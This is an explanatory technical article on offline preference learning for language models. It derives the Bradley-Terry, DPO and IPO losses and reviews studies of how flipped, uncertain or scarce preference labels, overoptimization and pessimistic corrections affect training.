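# Noisy and Scarce Preference Data in Offline Preference Learning

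## How a language model is trained on comparisons

Offline preference learning adjusts a language model using a fixed collection of comparisons, each recording that one answer to a prompt is better than another. It is part of post-training, which turns a network trained to continue internet text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) divides post-training into fine-tuning on examples of good answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preferences cover qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone or whether a summary kept the important point. People often find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to write a good one, so comparisons are relatively cheap to collect. They are also unreliable,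 because annotators misread answers and disagree with each other, and in many datasets the annotator is itself a language model. The label is the training procedure's only information about which answer is better, so the trained model's quality depends a good deal on how the procedure handles labels that are wrong or few.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In an invented example, a prompt asks how cold a household freezer should be. One answer gives minus 18 degrees Celsius and adds that food keeps for months. The other gives about zero degrees, on the grounds that anything colder wastes electricity. An annotator marks the minus-18 answer as better. The prompt $x$, the two answers and the mark form one preference pair. The minus-18 answer is the chosen answer $y_w$, and the zero-degree answer is the rejected answer $y_l$. The pair doesn't record how much better the chosen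 answer is or how sure the annotator was.

Learning from such records takes an assumption that links choices to quality. Most of the field uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden number, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

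$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Disagreement is therefore normal under this model, and at a gap of 1, about 27 of every 100 careful annotators will pick the weaker answer. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to the freezer question doesn't change them. This means nobody can recover absolute rewards from comparisons, but DPO depends on the same property.

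### Two stages: a reward model, then PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to improve a model using preference pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model serves as the starting policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

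Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so between 6 and 36 per prompt. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that puts out a single score. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

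which is the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model: the loss is small when chosen answers score well above rejected ones. This step already has trouble with limited data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass was enough to overfit, because the same answer kept turning up in different pairs; putting all of a prompt's pairs into one batch cured that. In a later check, their reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and about 70% for annotators they had never met.

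In the second stage the comparisons drop out of sight and the policy starts writing. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm) runs a loop:

1. Draw a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000, with no human labels attached.
2. Let the current policy write an answer.
3. Score the answer with the reward model, and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy makes the answer more probable than the reference model does.
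4. Adjust the policy so that choices which did better than expected become more probable, with a limit on the size of each step.
5. Go back to the first step with the adjusted policy.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the bookkeeping: the whole answer is one episode, each token (a word or a fragment of one) is an action, and the prompt plus the text so far is the state. The loop as a whole pursues this objective:

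$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree and grows as the policy drifts. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy will find low-quality answers that score highly. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* generally used 0.05 but found that 0.0325 worked better with some larger reward models, which fits the idea that the policy can drift further when the reward model is better.

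### DPO: the same objective without the loop

The two-stage route takes a lot of memory and computation because it keeps several large networks in memory (usually including a value network, which predicts future reward) and generates text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages.

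The derivation starts from the PPO objective with an arbitrary reward $r$. For one prompt, a little algebra turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\quad\text{and}\quad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

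The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled to sum to one. This is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

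$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a recorded choice in which no separate reward appears. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where the formula has $\pi^*$, and looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, yields the DPO loss:

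$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward, and the difference inside $\sigma$ is the margin. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the implicit reward in place of the score.

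At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so every margin is zero and every recorded choice has a predicted probability of one half. Suppose training doubles the probability of the minus-18 answer and halves that of the zero-degree answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the margin is then 0.14 and the predicted probability rises to only 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can produce this factor because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If both answers are a hundred tokens long, it is enough to raise each token's probability by about a tenth in the minus-18 answer and lower it by about a tenth in the other.

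DPO and PPO differ in more than notation. The last substitution replaces the ideal policy with a trained network. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this step as an approximation, and a finite set of pairs only loosely constrains the network. The two methods also use different texts. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, whereas PPO averages both reward and penalty over the answers the policy generates.

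### Offline, online and iterative training

Who wrote the answers under judgement, and when did the judging happen? Those two questions separate the main ways of training.

| | Who wrote the answers | When the judging happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Usually another model; sometimes the reference model | Before training began |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | Between rounds |
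| Online DPO and PPO | The policy as it stands at that step | At that step |

In the strict offline setting described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), nobody can query the source of the preferences after training starts. Rafailov and colleagues envisaged sampling pairs from the reference model, but they expected people to reuse public datasets. For that case, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers so that it would at least resemble the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) regards the mismatch between the data and the model as DPO's main limitation. The pairs often come from an older checkpoint or a different model family, and the policy's outputs move further from them as training continues.

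Iterative DPO trains in rounds. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. First, a preference model is trained on an ordinary set of preference pairs. The current policy then writes several answers to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on these new pairs. Everything after the first step repeats, typically with new prompts each round. Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step. In one version, summarised in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a second language model compares two new answers at every step because human judges would cost too much.

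These methods range from offline to fully online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that writes the answers. Training is offline when $s$ is infinite and fully online when $s=1$. The paper also tests values in between, such as 5, 10 and 100.

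Researchers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, and one of the disputes matters for label noise. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition, and that some researchers call PPO with a frozen reward model offline. They do so with some reason, because the human labels behind such a reward model are as old as those behind DPO, and often they are the same labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the online side of its comparison learns its preferences from the same dataset that the offline side trains on. PPO is still online by the two questions above, because the reward model scores new text during training, but no new human labels are added. Theoretical work often makes a more generous assumption. In the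 online setting of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), every round brings new labels from the true source of preferences, so later labels can outvote an early mistake. A frozen reward model can't be corrected this way, so a guarantee proved for the theoretical setting doesn't automatically apply to it.

Offline DPO spread quickly after 2023. *RLHF Workflow* credits the open-source project Zephyr with popularising it, and Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, attribute the prevalence of such methods to good performance and ease of implementation. By 2025 DPO had a strong rival in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online relative of PPO that scores several answers to a prompt against their average. Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, named DPO and GRPO as the standard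 methods, with GRPO widely used for reasoning models. In their tests, offline DPO trailed the online variants. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still calls the DPO objective the foundation of modern preference alignment, and Lambert's textbook counts DPO and its relatives among the core methods of post-training. These are researchers' descriptions, not counts of which developers use which method. Lambert notes that leading research often stays hidden inside large companies, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of the training of the biggest commercial models is purely offline.

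### Four faults of a preference dataset

People say "noisy data" for several problems that call for different remedies, and the freezer example can show each of them.

Wrong labels are the simplest case. The annotator misreads the question or clicks the wrong button, and the dataset records the zero-degree answer as better. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs whose labels are reversed in this way.

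Labels are uncertain when the two answers are almost equally good. If both answers give minus 18 and differ only in wording, the reward gap might be 0.2, and the Bradley-Terry model then predicts a 55–45 split among careful annotators. Neither choice would be a mistake, but the dataset records an annotator's choice exactly as it records a label on which everyone would agree.

When both answers are poor, the label can be correct even though the chosen text is bad. Tang and colleagues treat this as a separate hypothesis about why offline training might lag. They describe offline methods as a contrastive form of fine-tuning, which makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely, so one might expect these methods to do worse when even the chosen text is weak.

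Comparisons can be scarce in total, scarce on a given subject, or limited to one label per pair. The last is common even in large datasets. The Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers and a single preference label. With one label per pair, nobody can tell a wrong label from an uncertain one by looking at that pair alone. Agreement rates don't distinguish the two either. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could come from carelessness, close calls or both.

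### Where a label acts

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes DPO's use of preference data as "more direct" because the labels train the policy itself, while in RLHF they train a reward model. Each label in DPO acts on the probability of the text that the annotator judged, whereas a label in online training acts only through a reward model's scores on new text. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, the same rate of flipped labels should do more harm offline than online, which experiments could test.

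Suppose someone flips the label on the freezer pair, so that the zero-degree answer is marked as better. DPO then pushes the policy towards the exact text of that answer and away from the exact text of the minus-18 answer. A reward model trained on the same pair also shifts in the wrong direction, but the policy never trains on that pair. The error affects the policy only if the reward model overrates new answers that recommend zero degrees, and a few dozen correctly labelled comparisons about food storage might prevent that.

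This is still only a claim, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. The policy in DPO is also a neural network with parameters shared across all the pairs, so sound comparisons can correct a bad one there too. A reward model can also turn a consistent error into a general rule. If annotators regularly favour confident wrong answers, the model will reward confidence on prompts that no annotator saw, and PPO will train the policy to show more of it. Testing the claim also takes care, because switching from offline to online training usually changes the text and adds a separate preference model at the same time. Tang and colleagues attribute the general advantage of online training mainly to the fresh text, while Zhang and colleagues attribute much of it to the separate model.

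## One comparison per pair: how the loss treats scarce data

Most preference datasets hold a single label for each pair, and the DPO loss fits that label as though every annotator would agree with it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that if training runs to completion, the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, however large $\beta$ is. It also introduced a replacement loss, IPO (identity preference optimization), that keeps the margin between the two answers finite.

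### The optimal margin for a single pair

Suppose many annotators compare the two freezer answers and a share $p$ of them prefers the minus-18 answer. If $m$ is the margin in favour of that answer, the average DPO loss on the pair and its slope are

$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=\sigma(m)-p.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, which means $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The margin is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has shifted the odds between the two answers, so at the optimum that factor is

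$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)/\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With four votes out of five, $p/(1-p)$ is 4. The odds shift by a factor of $4^2=16$ at $\beta=0.5$ and by $4^{10}$, about 1.05 million, at $\beta=0.1$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Now suppose only one annotator votes, and picks the minus-18 answer. The observed $p$ is 1, and the slope $\sigma(m)-1$ is negative at every margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Because the chosen answer's probability can't exceed one, its ratio to the rejected answer's probability can grow without limit only if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

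Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that annotators can look unanimous about a pair when they aren't. If 80% of annotators would prefer the better answer, five votes will all go to it about a third of the time. A single vote always looks unanimous, and one time in five it will go to the other answer, even if no annotator makes a mistake. The infinite optimum then lies on the wrong side.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests DPO on three possible answers, a, b and c, with one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had three adjustable numbers and was trained ten times, for 18,000 steps each. DPO put all the probability on answer a at every regularisation strength tested. It also drives the probability of an answer that never wins to zero. According to the paper, this is likely the more common case in real data,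 because when there are many possible answers and few comparisons, most answers appear rarely and may never win.

### How hard a wrong label pulls

The optimum describes the end of training, while the gradient describes what a label does along the way. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope in $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))=-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through $\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]$, and the chain rule gives

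$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one in proportion to the weight $\sigma(-m)$. Rafailov and colleagues considered the weight important because their language model could degenerate without it.

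The weight concentrates training on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, which is sensible when the label is correct but gives wrong labels too much influence. Suppose the policy already favours the minus-18 answer by a margin of 2. A correct label then has a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.12$. If the annotator clicked the wrong answer, the margin of the recorded choice is $-2$ and the weight is $\sigma(2)=0.88$, about 7.4 times as large. A wrong label loses weight only as the policy comes to agree with it. If the policy improves instead, the ratio grows, reaching about 55 at a margin of 4.

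Whether the policy comes to agree with a wrong label depends on the other pairs. If the network responds to a group of similar pairs in the same way, they act like repeated labels of one pair. Correct and wrong labels then push the margin in opposite directions, and at a margin of 2 they balance when 12% of the group's labels are wrong, since $\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 2$ for $p=0.88$. But if the network can distinguish the mislabelled pair from its neighbours, they don't prevent it from fitting the wrong label, and large networks have enough capacity to memorise even random labels.

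### IPO's finite target

DPO's optimum can be infinite because the log-odds of being preferred have no upper limit. In log-odds, going from 99% to 99.9% preferred is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the preference probability itself, which can't exceed one, and subtracts a KL penalty as before. For recorded pairs Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this objective into a squared error:

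$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

They write $\tau$ for the constant called $\beta$ here. The target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting each pair twice, once in the recorded order with a target of $1/\beta$ and once reversed with a target of zero. Since the margin is $\beta h$, every pair has a target margin of one half.

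The table gives the factor by which the odds shift at each loss's optimum. Under IPO, with four votes against one, the targets of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ average to a margin of 0.3.

| Votes for the better answer | $\beta$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 1.05 million | 20 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.5 | no limit | 2.7 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | no limit | 148 |

The same $\beta$ gives different strengths of regularisation in the two losses, so a smaller number isn't better in itself. The important difference is in the single-vote rows, where $\beta$ still controls IPO's result. Under IPO, a wrong single vote moves the policy as far in the wrong direction as a correct one moves it in the right direction, but the distance is finite.

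*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that the uniform target of one half is too high for pairs of nearly equal answers and too low for pairs with an obvious winner. A single label can't show which kind of pair it belongs to, so the paper's method brings back a reward model to supply that information. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is relative to the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, if the reference model finds the rejected answer 1,000 times more probable than the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still finds it nearly 7 times more probable. Keeping the reference model's ranking in this way is a failure if the label is right, but a useful safeguard if the label is wrong.

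### Why a reward model might escape

The argument so far seems to apply to reward models as well as DPO. A reward model trains on the same logistic loss, so a single label also drives the gap between the two responses' scores to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept this and prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum.

In practice, developers regularise reward models and stop training while the models are still underfitted, so the gap between the two responses' scores stays finite. If the gap is 1, the ideal policy in the second stage multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. With a finite gap, the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. *Human Alignment of Large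 Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learnt reward as an important source of regularisation.

This answer assumes that the reward model is underfitted and that the DPO policy isn't equally restrained, but neither is guaranteed. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfitted within a single pass over the data, and developers can stop DPO early too. The IPO paper's experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no reward model, so they don't test the explanation. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) fault both routes for maximising an estimated reward as if it were exact. Both therefore favour an answer whose estimated reward is slightly higher, even if that estimate is far less certain.

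### What keeps margins finite in practice

The infinite margin is a limit that ordinary training runs don't reach. In a single pass over the data, each label contributes to one update, which moves the margin by a limited amount. The three-answer experiment also exaggerates the problem, because its policy had a separate number for each answer and was trained on the same three comparisons thousands of times. In a language model, answers share parameters, so sound comparisons can limit the effect of a bad one.

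Early stopping also helps if the developer knows when to stop. Barla and colleagues warn that validation loss, the loss on pairs held out of training, is only a loose guide to the quality of the model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) supports this warning. It found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs. Training loss was an equally poor guide. To choose when to stop, a developer therefore has to generate answers and have someone judge them.

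The same experiments show that $\beta$ matters in practice even if it drops out in the limit. The trained policy's distance from the reference model clearly depended on $\beta$ under every loss tested.

### Getting worse before the first pass is over

Overoptimization occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimized against the second model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it wasn't obvious that it would also overoptimize.

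Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss) at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. Where $\beta$ allowed a large drift, performance typically peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then declined. The decline also depended on model size, with the 1B model deteriorating almost at once and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showing little or no decline.

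These results partly fit the infinite-margin argument, since the loss with the finite target held up best. But the decline was already visible after a quarter of a pass, when training had used each pair at most once. Repeated fitting of individual labels can't explain a decline that early, which suggests a further cause. The experiment also included no deliberate label errors, and it measured quality by a judge's opinion.

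Their explanation is that a finite set of comparisons leaves the policy underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when those two answers are equally probable. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving both zero and putting everything on the third answer, which nobody judged. Each comparison constrains the difference between two answers but not their total probability.

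IPO's finite target doesn't solve this problem, because it also constrains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. In a small artificial task, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned a recurrent network on the preferred sequence and then trained it on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both compared sequences became less probable. A falling probability for the chosen answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model's output is getting worse. In the summarisation runs, win rates initially rose as the chosen summaries became less probable, and fell only after that decline passed a certain point.

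The Pythia models are small by current standards, so the exact stopping points probably won't transfer to larger ones, but overoptimization is still a problem. In 2026, Barla and colleagues described it as well known in DPO and reported that their remedy still improved on DPO with a 34-billion-parameter model.

### Pessimistic methods for sparse comparisons

Most recent remedies use pessimism. When the data provides little information about an answer, they treat its reward as near the low end of what is plausible. The methods differ mainly in how they measure uncertainty, which is hard to do with one label per pair.

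For each prompt, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build a graph that links the answers, with each link weighted by the number of times the two answers were compared. An answer with weak links receives a large uncertainty $\kappa$, and the method multiplies its probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ before rescaling. In a grid world with some risky moves and some rare comparisons, the return rose from 0.570 to 0.609 and constraint violations fell by 73%.

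This probably does not carry over to ordinary preference data. When a prompt has two answers and one comparison, the formula gives both answers the same penalty, which cancels out of their ratio. For their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues used a different score based on the model's own margins. Accuracy on a model with half a billion parameters stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval of 48% to about 67%. The gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers grew slightly, which is hard to count as success for a method meant to curb overconfidence.

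A simpler approach is to add an ordinary likelihood term. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a training objective that penalises the reward model for making any policy look much better than a baseline. Eliminating the reward turns this penalty into a constant times the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the baseline's answers. If the baseline represents the dataset, this term keeps the total probability of the dataset's answers from dwindling, which a loss based only on differences can't do. The loss also includes a noise term for each pair, which in effect caps the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ at a chosen level. A cap of 0.5, for example, would reduce a wrong label's weight from 0.88 to 0.5.

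PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, measures uncertainty by disagreement between models. It splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a small add-on to the same language model on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss, and scores each answer by the lowest adjusted probability that any of these models gives it. A wrong label affects the training of only one model. If it raises the probability of a bad answer, the other models can keep that answer's score low, but if it lowers the probability of a good answer, the error can lower the score too. PEPO samples answers from one model and accepts or rejects them based on their scores, so it needs more attempts when the models disagree. It consistently did better than DPO in tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. The proof behind the method covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts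 and answers.

PEPO also works without access to the model that generated the training answers. Some earlier pessimistic methods need that model's probabilities, or a close substitute. Outsiders can't compute these probabilities for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that includes answers from GPT-4.

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use part of the labelled data to find out how far to trust the rest. They train a pilot policy with DPO and check its predictions on held-out labels. They use the errors to work out which outcomes they can't rule out for any new pair at a chosen error rate, and which reward gaps are compatible with those outcomes. The final policy trains on unlabelled pairs, against the least favourable gap among those compatible with each pair.

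For two answers, their definitions make the best margin zero if the check can't rule out either outcome, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. If the check leaves only one outcome, the best margin is finite and depends on the error rates chosen in advance. For example, with a tolerated error of 1% for outcomes and 10% for reward gaps, the best margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

The measured benefit is small. On rankings of six answers with Qwen3-8B, the sets of rankings that the method couldn't rule out were 2.78% smaller than with plain DPO, and pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings. Liu and colleagues also prove that the method's caution can leave a bias that adding unlabelled pairs doesn't remove if the number of calibration labels stays fixed.

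None of these methods can recover preferences that the data doesn't contain. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of every purely offline method. The bound depends on coverage, roughly how often the model that wrote the dataset's answers would produce the answers the best policy tends to produce. If that model almost never writes such answers, even correct labels provide little information about them, and a developer needs either far more comparisons or answers from a different source.

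## Labels flipped at known rates: the damage and the losses that correct for it

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers measure the harm by creating the errors themselves. They label pairs of answers with a gold reward model, add errors at a known rate, train a policy on the result and score it with the same gold reward model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for DPO at noise rates from 5% to 50% in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Moderate noise did less harm than the most quoted figure from their paper suggests. Other teams have changed the DPO loss to correct for flipped labels. The best corrections undo the damage on an easy task with random flips, but only part of it on real conversations.

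### Three kinds of noise on two tasks

The policy was T5-Large (770 million parameters). The gold reward model was T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), which Gao and colleagues trained on human comparisons for each task. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in Anthropic's dialogues. For each prompt, the fine-tuned policy generated eight answers, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs. A simulated annotator picked the better answer in each pair, and DPO trained the policy on these choices with $\beta=0.5$. The score was the trained policy's win rate against the policy before DPO.

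The simulated annotators made mistakes in three ways. Random noise flips each label with the same probability, like a misclick. Under stochastic noise, the annotator picks the first answer with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))/T\big)$, so most mistakes fall on pairs of similar quality, and a higher temperature $T$ produces more mistakes. Under Gaussian noise, the annotator adds a separate random error to each answer's reward and picks the answer with the higher total, which imitates an inaccurate reward model. For the last two, the researchers raised the temperature or the spread of the errors until labels on 1,000 examples disagreed with the gold model at the intended rate.

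At $T=1$, stochastic noise is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the gold rewards. Judging by the published settings, this corresponds to a noise rate of about 21% for the summaries and 29% for the dialogues. If the gold rewards are on the right scale, careful annotators who disagree exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would be counted as mislabelling pairs at these rates. So a noise rate in this experiment can include close calls as well as mistakes.

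Win rates fell as noise rose. Below a noise rate of 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time. At 50%, where labels are random, it lost more often than it won.

The abstract reports the larger drop without this condition, and later papers have repeated it. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, states in its introduction that a 10% increase in noise may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. But the only ten-point step in the range above 40% is from 40% to 50%, and at 50% the labels carry no information. When a dataset's noise rate rises from 10% to 20%, the measured drop is under ten points.

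The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. This conclusion holds only for errors without a consistent direction, since none of the simulated annotators regularly favoured long or confident answers.

### Regularisation didn't help, and filtering helped selectively

Raising $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, generally didn't limit the damage, and in some of the summarisation runs it made things worse. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly reduced the win rate.

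Filtering worked better. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair from the gap between the two gold rewards, $\sigma(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l))$, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but still improved results on both tasks at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data. Filtering didn't help against random flips at any threshold.

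A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the filter's confidence apparently reflected the size of the reward gap and not whether the recorded label agreed with the gold model. The filter therefore discards close pairs, where stochastic and Gaussian mistakes are concentrated. Random flips are equally common among close and clear pairs, so discarding close pairs leaves their rate unchanged. A filter that checked the direction of each label against a good reward model could find many random flips. The gains against stochastic and Gaussian noise are probably larger than a developer would see, because the filter used the gold reward model, which no developer has.

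### Why random flips keep the order of preferences

Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer the minus-18 answer to the freezer question, and random noise then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A recorded label favours that answer if an annotator chose it and no flip occurred, or if an annotator chose the other and a flip did occur. The probability of this is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

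As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the flips move every preference closer to a tie but don't reverse any, so $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. If 90% of careful annotators prefer the minus-18 answer, it is still the preferred answer in 74% of the labels at a flip rate of 20%, and in 58% at a flip rate of 40%.

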